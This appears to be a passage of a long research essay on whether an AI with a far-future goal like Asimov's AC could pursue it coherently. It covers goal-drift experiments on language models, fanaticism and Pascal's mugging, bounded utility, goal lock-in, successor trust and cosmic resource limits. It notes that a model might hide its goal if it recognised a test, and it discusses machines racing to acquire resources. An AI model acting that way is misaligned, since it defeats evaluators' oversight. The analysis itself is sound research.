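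Arike and colleagues also tested whether a means could turn into an end. They told the models to pursue one goal temporarily, as a step towards another, and then return to the original. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models drifted afterwards. For example, some failed to sell shares they had bought only for the temporary goal. On a larger scale, a machine that saved energy to make paperclips might similarly go on saving it for its own sake. However, Arike and colleagues found evidence that much of the drift came from models copying patterns in their own earlier actions, which is different from acquiring a new final goal.

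Newer models do much better at the basic test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a clearer statement of the goal and a different drift score. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, many continued its mistakes. In the hardest version, where the older model had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and then failed to switch back properly, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps.

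Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched to the new one. So a model can stick to a goal after its instructions change because it is imitating its own past behaviour, and that kind of persistence is poor evidence that the model values the goal.

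All these experiments gave the model its goal in written instructions. They measure how well a model follows an assignment, which would matter if people assigned AC's problem to a machine, but they don't measure what training would lead a model to pursue without being asked.

### Wrong goals or incoherent behaviour?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

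error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy.

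Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to stay on course. If advanced AI follows this pattern, it may cause accidents more often than it pursues a hostile plan, and it would be unlikely to go wrong by working steadily towards one cosmic goal.

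But the incoherent share of errors can rise without behaviour getting more erratic overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 3, with 1 from bias and 2 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 40 per cent to 67 per cent, but the larger model's variance is half that of the small one. Bias also doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. A model can give the same wrong answer to a physics question every time because it has misunderstood the physics.

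Averaging can also reduce incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. They note that this is impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. But a machine looking for a flaw in the second law would spend much of its time on calculations, which it could repeat as often as its energy allowed.

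*Utility Engineering* gives some opposing evidence. Larger models make choices that fit a single utility function better. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they valued most more than 60 per cent of the time. The two findings are compatible, because a model could have orderly preferences and still fail to follow them during a long task.

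Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that if the objectives were badly chosen, most errors would become consistent ones as models improve. They made only a first attempt to study open-ended questions, for which bias is hard to define, and a goal like AC's has no set of correct answers to check against.

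### Testing for a longer reach

In all of these experiments, a model that cared about the year 10^14 could behave exactly like one that cared only about finishing its current task. The longest delay in any of them was 50 years, in a question about money. A test could distinguish the two models only by offering a choice they would make differently, such as whether to accept a worse result today in return for a benefit long after the stars have burned out.

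Researchers could easily describe that choice to a model, but its answer would be hard to interpret. Language models learn from human writing, including moral philosophy and science fiction, so a model could speak favourably about saving the universe without that aim affecting anything else it did. A model that did have such a goal might hide it if it understood the purpose of the test. Better evidence would come from methods that could reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, or from a model repeatedly choosing to give up something it otherwise pursued, before it was able to recognise a test.

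## Whether a tiny chance of success should outweigh everything else

Suppose someone builds a machine with goals for the far future. It can't be certain that the second law and the cosmological constant impose permanent limits, because physicists have revised well-tested laws before. So it has to decide how much energy to use looking for an exception that probably doesn't exist.

A machine with AC's goal values nothing else, so it will search at any chance of success above zero. The decision is harder for a machine that also values something it is certain to get.

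### A certain good or a long shot

A machine that values computation might have enough energy for 10^120 operations, roughly Krauss and Starkman's limit. Under option A, it spends them all on work it values. Under option B, it spends them all looking for a loophole, such as a way to keep thinking forever as the universe cools. With probability p, it succeeds and can then perform operations without limit. If it fails, it gets nothing, because the search itself has no value to it.

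If utility rises in proportion to the number of operations, a prize of V operations makes B worth pV, so B is better whenever V is more than 10^120/p. The prize must exceed 10^126 operations when p is one in a million, 10^150 when p is 10^-30, and 10^1120 when p is 10^-1000. An unlimited future can supply a prize of any finite size, so the machine chooses B for any fixed p.

A real machine could divide its energy. Early research often achieves more than later research, so let the chance of success rise with the square root of the share spent. One per cent of the energy then gives a tenth of the full chance p. If the share is x and the prize is R times what option A offers, the machine maximises

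(1 − x) + p√x R,

and the best share is x = (pR/2)², or everything if that comes to more than 1. With p = 10^-30, the machine spends 0.25 per cent of its energy on the search when R is 10^29, and 25 per cent when R is 10^30. Once R reaches 2 × 10^30, it spends everything.

Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism, meaning a preference for a tiny chance of a vast enough payoff over any certain finite good.

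### The case for taking the bet

A machine might not maximise expected utility. People often argue that advanced AI would have to act as if it did, or others could exploit it, but *Will AI avoid exploitation?* concludes that this argument fails. However, the best recent arguments for fanaticism don't depend on expected utility maximisation, because they start from weaker assumptions.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years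 that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Someone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call the first response timidity. It implies that at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in the probability of winning.

They argue that this is hard to accept even when the payoff was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a rescue plan has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A new version is just as likely to succeed but saves 10,000, except that in one success out of a hundred it saves 999. That seems much better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the plan has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody otherwise. A timid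 theory implies that the original plan can be at least as good as one like this, although every change seemed to improve it.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives an example close to the machine's choice. A donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly prevent one malaria death or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter expected to be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson calls this Dyson's Wager, after Freeman Dyson's plan for endless thought. He accepts that our universe probably has the wrong structure for the plan, but argues that the research is the better choice even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

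One of Wilkinson's arguments assumes that multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same number shouldn't change which is better. Suppose you reject fanaticism, and think that no prize with a one-in-a-trillion chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If you think some such prize is better than saving one life for certain, multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 reverses your ranking, which violates the assumption. If you instead think no such prize beats even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any prize at the lower one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd.

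His other main argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose you care about the total value of all history, including whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, about which you are very uncertain. If the uncertainty is wide enough, saving one more life for certain hardly affects your chance of reaching any particular total. A long shot with a large enough prize can improve that chance more, whichever total you pick, so it seems the better option. An opponent of fanaticism must then take the long shot, even though they know they would reject it if they learned exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, whatever it was.

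### The case against

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) shows how someone could exploit a person who lets a tiny chance of a huge reward outweigh everything else. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, claiming to have magical powers and promising him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected reward is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Anyone who claimed to know how to reverse entropy could take energy in the same way from a machine that reasoned like Pascal.

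This problem can arise even if no one lies to the machine, however. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions will affect it. Searching for a loophole in the second law of thermodynamics is more like this version, since the machine would base both the prize and the chance of winning it on its own understanding of physics.

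Fanaticism also conflicts with basic principles of choice. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the gamble is worth more than any amount it could pay. Suppose a fanatic has a ticket to one such gamble. Whatever it pays, the fanatic would swap the winnings for a ticket to a second, independent gamble of the same kind, even though the two tickets were equally good beforehand. So a fanatic can also know in advance that learning more will change its mind, which weakens Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory faces a similar problem, even if it doesn't use expected utility.

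They also describe a case very close to Asimov's story. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, correctly, that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can spend their resources on creating a utopia or on searching for the infinite payoff. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. They will become more and more certain that it is hopeless, but never certain enough to stop. AC would have ended the same way if Asimov had not written it to succeed.

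### When expected utility has no answer

A machine with unbounded utility may be unable to compare A and B at all. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that, like AIXI, gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. Typically, a hypothesis's probability halves for each extra bit in the program that describes it. But a slightly longer program can describe a vastly larger payoff, and de Blanc proves that the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

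1. List all possible programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces.
2. No computable function can stay above B forever. If one did, someone could use it to write a program whose output was larger than the function allowed for that program's own place in the list.
3. The agent's probabilities may shrink no faster than some computable function. So B(n) is infinitely often larger than 1 divided by the probability of a matching hypothesis, one that fits all the evidence and has a payoff of at least B(n).
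4. Each of these hypotheses therefore contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, in size if not in sign.

A sum of infinitely many terms of that size does not converge to a finite value. Every payoff in the proof is finite, so the problem arises even if the agent rules out infinite rewards.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that act over time. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every plan is either infinite or undefined. The proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc admits is questionable. It might not apply to a machine whose utility depends on real operations and not just reports of them. It also might not apply to a machine that excludes some computable hypotheses or has a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function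 may be the simplest solution.

The forum post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* questions whether any agent could have unbounded utility, since the universe is finite. But this objection works only if the machine is certain that the universe is finite, and an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis can't be certain of that.

### Putting a limit on utility

A bounded utility function has a maximum that no outcome can exceed. A simple one for n operations is

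U = n / (n + K),

which approaches 1 as n grows. K is the number of operations that gets the machine halfway to the maximum. If K is 10^120, option A has a utility of 1/2. Option B has an expected utility of at most p, so the machine chooses A unless p is more than 1/2.

If the machine can divide its energy, it may still spend some on the search. The table uses the same square-root rule, with p = 10^-30 and an unlimited prize.

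| K | Utility of option A | Best share to spend on the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10^100 | 1 − 10^-20 | 2.5 × 10^-61 |
| 10^120 | 1/2 | 10^-60 |
| 10^150 | 10^-30 | 25 per cent |

The machine in the middle row uses a negligible share of its energy, but that is still enough for 10^60 operations, far more than all the computers ever built have performed. This depends on the first steps being very productive. If the chance of success rose only in proportion to the energy used, the machines in the top two rows wouldn't search at all.

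The bottom row shows that a bound doesn't guarantee moderation. When K is far above what the machine can certainly achieve, its utility is almost proportional to computation over that range, so the machine behaves much like a fanatic. To choose K, designers would need some idea of how much computation was available.

Bounded utility can also make the choice depend on distant events. Suppose the machine with K = 10^120 has a one-in-a-million chance of success with option B. If nobody else exists, it chooses A, which is worth 1/2, over B, which is worth about one millionth on average. But if it values computation wherever it happens, and ten billion distant civilisations have each performed 10^120 operations, A adds only about 10^-20 to its utility. B adds about 10^-16 on average, so the machine chooses B. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every timid theory has some dependence of this kind if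 distant goods count in full.

They also point out that bounded utility still gives weight to unlikely outcomes, but to losses rather than gains. A machine with K = 10^100 is so close to its maximum utility that even a guaranteed unlimited future would add only 10^-20. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its energy store will leak and leave it with only 10^100 operations. Removing that risk is worth 50 billion times as much as the unlimited future. This machine would guard against unlikely disasters before it devoted noticeable resources to reversing entropy.

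Designers who aren't sure that utility should be bounded might add a second, unbounded term with one trillionth of the weight, which can undo the bound. With p = 10^-30, the machine with K = 10^120 would then prefer B once the prize exceeded about 5 × 10^161 operations.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. A machine that ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 would spend no energy on a 10^-30 chance of reversing entropy. But if the chance is 1.1 in 100,000 and the machine's utility is proportional to computation, a large enough prize would make it spend everything on the search, so the rule still allows fanaticism above the threshold.

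The rule must also specify what counts as one outcome. Any future can happen in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, so a machine that treated each variation as a separate outcome would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores only the very best and very worst results, except to break ties. This version also gives nothing to the 10^-30 search, but near the cut-off it treats a slight loss of probability as more important than any gain in the prize.

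The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring small probabilities on practical grounds. He argues that agents can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a sensible rule must let them treat a chance close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off would then need a margin of error of its own, and so would the new cut-off, until the agent could ignore everything.

Another defence, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that people live too briefly for long shots to average out. A machine that lasted for aeons could make many more attempts. A million independent experiments, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, but a machine that ignored tiny chances and judged each experiment separately would run none of them. Experiments on the second law aren't independent in this way, because if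 the law has no exceptions, they will all fail.

### How much credence does a loophole deserve?

The remaining answer is to question the probability p. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies to Bostrom that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise grows. If p falls in proportion as the prize R grows, making a larger promise doesn't help the mugger. For example, if pR stays at 0.1, the machine with unbounded utility spends 0.25 per cent of its energy on the search, however large the prize.

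This argument works better against a mugger's promises than against prizes that physics might allow. A mugger can promise any number, so a larger promise is a reason for more suspicion. But if dark energy fades to nothing and a machine can build clocks and memories that last, the same physics that allows 10^150 operations also allows 10^1000. As the prize grows, the probability p therefore stops falling once it reaches the machine's credence that both conditions hold.

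The economist Robin Hanson proposed a stricter limit, the "leverage penalty". Roughly, if you seem able to affect N people, your starting credence in that should be about 1/N, because very few people could be in such a position. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* notes Yudkowsky's objection that this could penalise claims probable enough to take seriously. Suppose the penalty for a loophole is 10^-30. A 5-sigma discovery by the machine's own instruments would multiply the odds by at most about 270,000 in the simplest case. The credence would still be below 10^-24, so the machine would go on dismissing the loophole despite good evidence for it.

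The opposite mistake is to use a theory's own probabilities as if the theory were certain. According to statistical mechanics, a mug of tea has a tiny chance of separating by luck into warm and cool halves. That isn't the chance that entropy can be reversed, because the theory could be wrong. If the machine thinks there is one chance in 10^30 that the theory has left out something useful, that possibility matters far more than the chance of a fluke. Nobody has a reliable way to set that number. Every failed attempt to break the second law should lower it, but not to zero. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* makes the same point about infinite value, which we can't be completely sure is impossible. It adds that it would be suspiciously convenient if the tiny chances on each side always cancelled out exactly.

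How much the machine should devote to the search depends on the chance that the search makes a difference, which is lower than the chance that a loophole exists. If dark energy is fading, it will fade whether or not the machine studies it. The search helps only if the machine finds something it can use and wouldn't otherwise have found in time.

Small errors in p can also have large effects. With unbounded utility and a prize 10^29 times as large as option A, raising p from 10^-30 to 2 × 10^-29 raises the best share from 0.25 per cent to 100 per cent. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) explores how far Pascal could protect himself by allowing for mistakes about his expected utilities. A machine that did this might limit the resources it committed on the basis of any one estimate, or first use a few resources to improve the estimate.

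If years of fruitless searching reduce p tenfold, the bounded machine with K = 10^120 cuts its spending a hundredfold, while the machine with unbounded utility and an unlimited prize doesn't cut its spending at all.

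## Whether a goal could last that long

A search that takes aeons is worth starting only if the machine that finishes it has the same goal as the machine that began it. Value drift, an unintended change in an agent's goals over time or across its successors, could change that goal before the search ends, even if the drift were extremely slow.

Suppose a machine has a chance r of losing its goal each year. Its chance of keeping the goal for t years is (1 − r)^t, or about e^(−rt) when r is small. If the yearly risk is one in a million, the machine has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping its goal for a million years, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of keeping it for ten million. To be 99 per cent sure of keeping it until ordinary star formation ends, in about 10^14 years, its yearly risk must be about 10^-16. Tests of goal drift in current language models last for dozens of steps, so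 they couldn't detect a risk that small.

Gradual change follows a similar rule. A goal that shifts a millionth of the way towards a different one each year becomes that other goal in a million years. If each year's shift is in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel and covering the same distance takes about a trillion years, which is still only a tenth of the time Asimov's computer spends on its problem.

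### Copies and repair

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that a civilisation run by advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals, and competently pursue them, for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. By lock-in they mean fixing features of a civilisation, such as its goals, for an extremely long time. They claim only that such lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

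They first argue that a civilisation could store digital copies of whole artificial minds, restart them later, and ask them about situations nobody had foreseen. A written constitution, by contrast, records only part of what its drafters meant. The stored minds would stay intact as long as somebody replaced damaged copies.

Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent daily chance of being destroyed by an accident. If nobody replaces the lost ones, the last of five copies survives about six years on average. With a million copies, the last survives only about 39 years, because each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds about six years.

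If somebody replaces each lost copy within a day, the record disappears only if all five copies fail on the same day. The chance of that on any given day is 0.001^5, or 10^-15, so the record has a 99.96 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. Each extra copy makes the expected survival time a thousand times longer. With 35 copies, the chance of losing the record before galaxy-sized black holes evaporate, in about 10^98 years, is less than one in 20,000.

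Repair can also correct small errors inside a copy. Suppose each bit of memory has a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance of flipping each day. The machine stores every bit five times, and once a day it resets each group of five to the majority value. An error becomes permanent only if at least three of the five flip on the same day. For a petabyte of data, about 8 × 10^15 bits, the chance of any permanent error in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000.

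These figures assume that copies fail independently. If some disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of destroying everything on Earth, 35 copies on Earth are no safer from it than five. Finnveden and his co-authors think natural disasters on that scale are rare, and that the main danger would be dust blocking out the Sun for a few years. A civilisation with other sources of energy could survive that. It would also have to move into space before the Sun expands in a few billion years.

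### Checking against the original

A machine with a perfect record of its goal could still stop pursuing that goal. If an AI system keeps its goal in a separate file, protecting the file may be enough to preserve the goal. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI systems are similar, learning something new might change their goals.

The civilisation could respond by regularly testing its AI systems against the stored original and restarting them from it if they had changed. Comparing each version with the previous one instead could let small changes add up. If the test allowed a difference of up to one part in a million, a million successive versions could all pass and the last could have a completely different goal. Testing against the original ensures that every version that passes is within one part in a million of it.

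This requires a way to measure how far a goal has changed. An error-correcting code can repair a file because the file has a definite correct version, but nobody has a list of correct behaviour for every new situation. In *The Control Problem*, an online discussion, one participant similarly objects that error-correcting codes don't offer the same protection at higher levels of a system's operation.

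Identical copies also share blind spots. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but every copy approves the change because they all have the same flaw in reasoning and miss the mistake. AI systems with different designs might catch it, if their flaws were different too.

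An extremely cautious civilisation could ban any reasoning that might change its goals, but this would end progress in philosophy. A machine trying to reverse entropy could hardly accept such a ban, since it might have to rethink what entropy is, and new physics can leave an old goal without a clear meaning. Better tests would reduce the risk of a shared mistake, but the machine has to judge those tests with its own reasoning, so it can never check all of that reasoning from outside.

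### Keeping a record after the stars

Replacing copies every day becomes difficult once the stars have gone out and energy is scarce. The machine would then need memory that lasts a very long time without repair.

A stored bit is typically an object resting on one side of an energy barrier. The probability that heat knocks it across is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. If the object has a trillion chances to cross every second, a barrier of 100 kT holds it for about 10^24 years on average, and a barrier of 200 kT for about 10^67 years. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the barrier.

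Quantum tunnelling continues even in extreme cold, but it is much rarer for objects that are heavier or have farther to move. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the matter in a supercluster of galaxies could store about 10^69 bits in practice. At the de Sitter temperature, the lowest that the surroundings will reach, tunnelling would hardly ever flip these bits. But Dyson estimates that the hardware itself would flow like a liquid over about 10^65 years, erasing even an inscription in diamond. The largest black holes would take about 10^33 times longer than that to evaporate.

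The machine must therefore keep repairing its memory, and it uses energy whenever it erases the record of an error. Suppose it stores a petabyte at five sites, with five copies of each bit at every site, and erases and rewrites everything once a year. It would make about 2 × 10^115 erasures by the time the largest black holes evaporate. Even at the de Sitter temperature, the Sun's entire mass-energy would power only about 7 × 10^99. If the machine rewrote everything once every 10^20 years instead, it would need about 2 × 10^95 erasures, well below that limit.

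With repairs that far apart, the hardware would have to be extremely reliable. As a rough guide, if each copy had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in the 10^20 years between repairs, 27 copies would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting until the black holes are gone. The machine would also need a clock that still worked at the end of each interval. Nobody knows how to build such hardware or such a clock, but these are engineering problems.

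Proton decay, if it happens, is more serious, because making more copies doesn't help when the material they are made of decays. Sandberg and colleagues use 10^43 kilograms of matter in their supercluster example, or about 6 × 10^69 protons and neutrons. After about 160 average proton lifetimes, practically none would be left. If that lifetime is 10^37 years, this would happen long before the largest black holes evaporated. The goal could then survive only in a memory made of something else, such as electrons, and nobody has shown how to make one that would last.

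### Trusting a successor

A machine that only copied itself could avoid most drift, but it would never become more intelligent. If reversing entropy requires better reasoning than the machine has, it will need to build an improved successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how hard it is to make a successor more intelligent than its maker that still works reliably towards the maker's goal. The maker can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would already be able to do the same work itself.

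Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance. By this definition, an agent can also trust its own future self. *Seeking Collaborators* describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

The best-known problem for self-trust is the Löbian obstacle, which also causes the puzzle of the button that nobody presses. A machine that acts only on proofs can't predict a more intelligent successor's actions and check them one at a time, so it needs to prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if both use the same logic. By the theorem, if a system of logic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can already prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement, including 1 = 2, could therefore prove that 1 = 2.

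The machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker system of logic, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. A machine that started with a million levels of logic to give up could approve at most a million generations.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the new machine think but not act. The new machine would look for proofs, and the old one would decide what to do with each result, without having to approve all the new machine's future judgements in advance. Another option is to restrict which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Either arrangement would help protect the goal, but the original machine would still limit the whole system.

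Other researchers have changed the assumptions that lead to the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard models of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if an agent can reason about statements that refer to themselves. These models assume that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything its logic can prove. The paper offers two systems that avoid the inconsistency and still plausibly describe knowledge and belief.

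*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether machines should require proof at all. AI's recent successes have come from statistical learning, not logic. A proof about the physical world also depends on assumptions about how likely different worlds are and how reliable the machine's memory is, so it is no more certain than a statistical calculation based on the same assumptions.

An agent that reasons with probabilities avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it still needs a reason to trust itself. Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once, and they prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. They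 find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in advance, so its later self has nothing to work out.

In the other version, the agent makes each decision as it arises, and it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press either a green or a red button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. An agent like this might do better if it rewrote itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that it has no reason to, but only if they assume that it never faces such a problem, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

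They also try more detailed assumptions about how the agent predicts its own later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an informal online note, finds that if those predictions are slightly wrong, the error carries over directly to the result, so an agent may see a small advantage in modifying itself. The advantage disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

The Löbian obstacle is therefore a limit in principle only for machines that require a certain kind of proof. Whether a machine could have good grounds to trust a more intelligent successor remains an open problem. Even if that problem were solved, a machine that wanted its successor to share its goal could still make a mistake when building it. To be 99 per cent sure of preserving its goal through a billion rebuilds, it would have to limit the risk of such a mistake to about 10^-11 per rebuild. It would do better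 to make its improvements in a few carefully tested steps and then switch to exact copying.

### Regions that lose contact

A machine that spread through space would also have to keep its parts in agreement. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation so large that a message takes 326 million years to cross it. If each region's goal has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing each year, there is a 28 per cent chance that it will change while the region's last message is still on the way.

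Eventually the messages would stop. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, light from outside our local supercluster will arrive stretched by a factor of more than 5,000. A message that took an hour to send would then take about seven months to receive. The same factor applies again every 150 billion years, so after 300 billion years that message would take nearly 3,000 years. In a little over two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays would be stretched to wavelengths longer than the width of the de Sitter horizon.

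Better transmitters could not restore contact, because the speed of light and the expansion of space set the limit. Each region would have to rely on its own copies of the goal. If each of 1,000 isolated regions had a 1 per cent chance of drifting from the goal, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 1 in 23,000. But about 990 would probably keep it, and the growing distances would protect them from the regions that had changed. Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that decisions made before the colonists left could remain in force without further contact, especially if the colonies had been designed to enforce them.

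A civilisation or machine could avoid splitting up if it stayed within one supercluster and brought matter home from elsewhere before the expansion of space carried that matter out of reach. Moving the matter would use up most of it. On Sandberg and colleagues' figures, a civilisation could bring home only 7.7 per cent of the mass within reach, even if its colonists travelled at almost the speed of light and could use dark matter and thin gas as fuel. That would still be about 2,700 times the mass of the supercluster.

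### Competition

Even a machine with perfect records could lose to a rival that keeps none. If one civilisation spends part of its resources protecting its goal and another spends everything on growth, the second will grow faster. After enough time, agents that put growth first might control most of the universe.

The strength of this effect depends on how much protecting a goal slows growth. Suppose two civilisations grow exponentially from the same size, and the careful one grows 1 per cent more slowly because it uses 1 per cent of its resources to guard its goal. When the careless one has grown by a factor of G, the careful one has grown by a factor of G^0.99. Matter within reach is limited, so G is too. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation expanding at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^52 kilograms. If each civilisation began with one kilogram,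 the careless one would be only about three times larger than the careful one by the time it had grown to that size. If protection halved the growth rate, the careless one would be about 10^26 times larger.

Protecting the goal should take few resources, because the machine needs extra copies of only a few crucial files. Storing 25 copies of everything it ever computed would be a much greater handicap. Stability might also make a civilisation more competitive, since one whose parts drifted towards different goals could break into factions that a united rival could defeat. A machine with a distant goal also has reasons to gather resources quickly. The goal is most at risk if the machine can keep up with rivals only by accepting changes that make it grow faster but weaken its commitment to the goal.

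Finnveden and his co-authors avoid most of this problem by assuming that one institution has already gained uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and stop any rival from becoming a threat. They accept that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in, and that the institution might meet an alien civilisation that is already stronger. Better storage and error correction would help little against such a rival.

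## What a machine with such a goal would do first

A goal set 10^14 years away could affect what a machine does in its first century, though it isn't obvious that it would, since the smallest stars won't burn out for another ten trillion years. One reason to hurry is that nearly all the matter the machine could use will be out of reach long before then. Another is that getting hold of the matter first might protect its goal from a stronger rival.

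### A shrinking supply of galaxies

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe anyone starting from Earth could still affect, assuming that dark energy is a cosmological constant. A light signal sent today could eventually reach every galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years, but none beyond. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, where light arrives stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image, lie beyond it.

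The boundary itself hardly moves, but the expansion of space carries about three galaxies across it every year. Ord calculates how much a civilisation would lose by leaving later:

| Delay before leaving | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02 per cent |
| 100 million years | about 2 per cent |
| 1 billion years | about 20 per cent |
| 10 billion years | about 80 per cent |
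| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

These shares are about the same at any steady speed above 2 per cent of the speed of light, although a slower fleet reaches far fewer galaxies in total.

All these figures depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. If w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, stays between −1 and −1/3, only a finite number of galaxies will ever be reachable, as with a cosmological constant. If dark energy faded enough for the acceleration to end for good, and the universe didn't collapse, a traveller could eventually reach any galaxy, and this reason for leaving early would disappear.

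### What a launch would take

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask in *Eternity in six hours* what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy within reach, using only technology that known physics allows. The payload is a replicator, a machine that uses whatever material it finds to build other equipment and copies of itself. They give it a mass of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a large tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a self-copying probe in a cautious design from 1980.

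A replicator moving at these speeds would fly straight through its target galaxy, so it has to carry a rocket to stop. The rocket makes up nearly all of the launch mass.

| Rocket for stopping | Launch mass | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50 per cent | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80 per cent | 762 million | 6 hours |
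| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99 per cent | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

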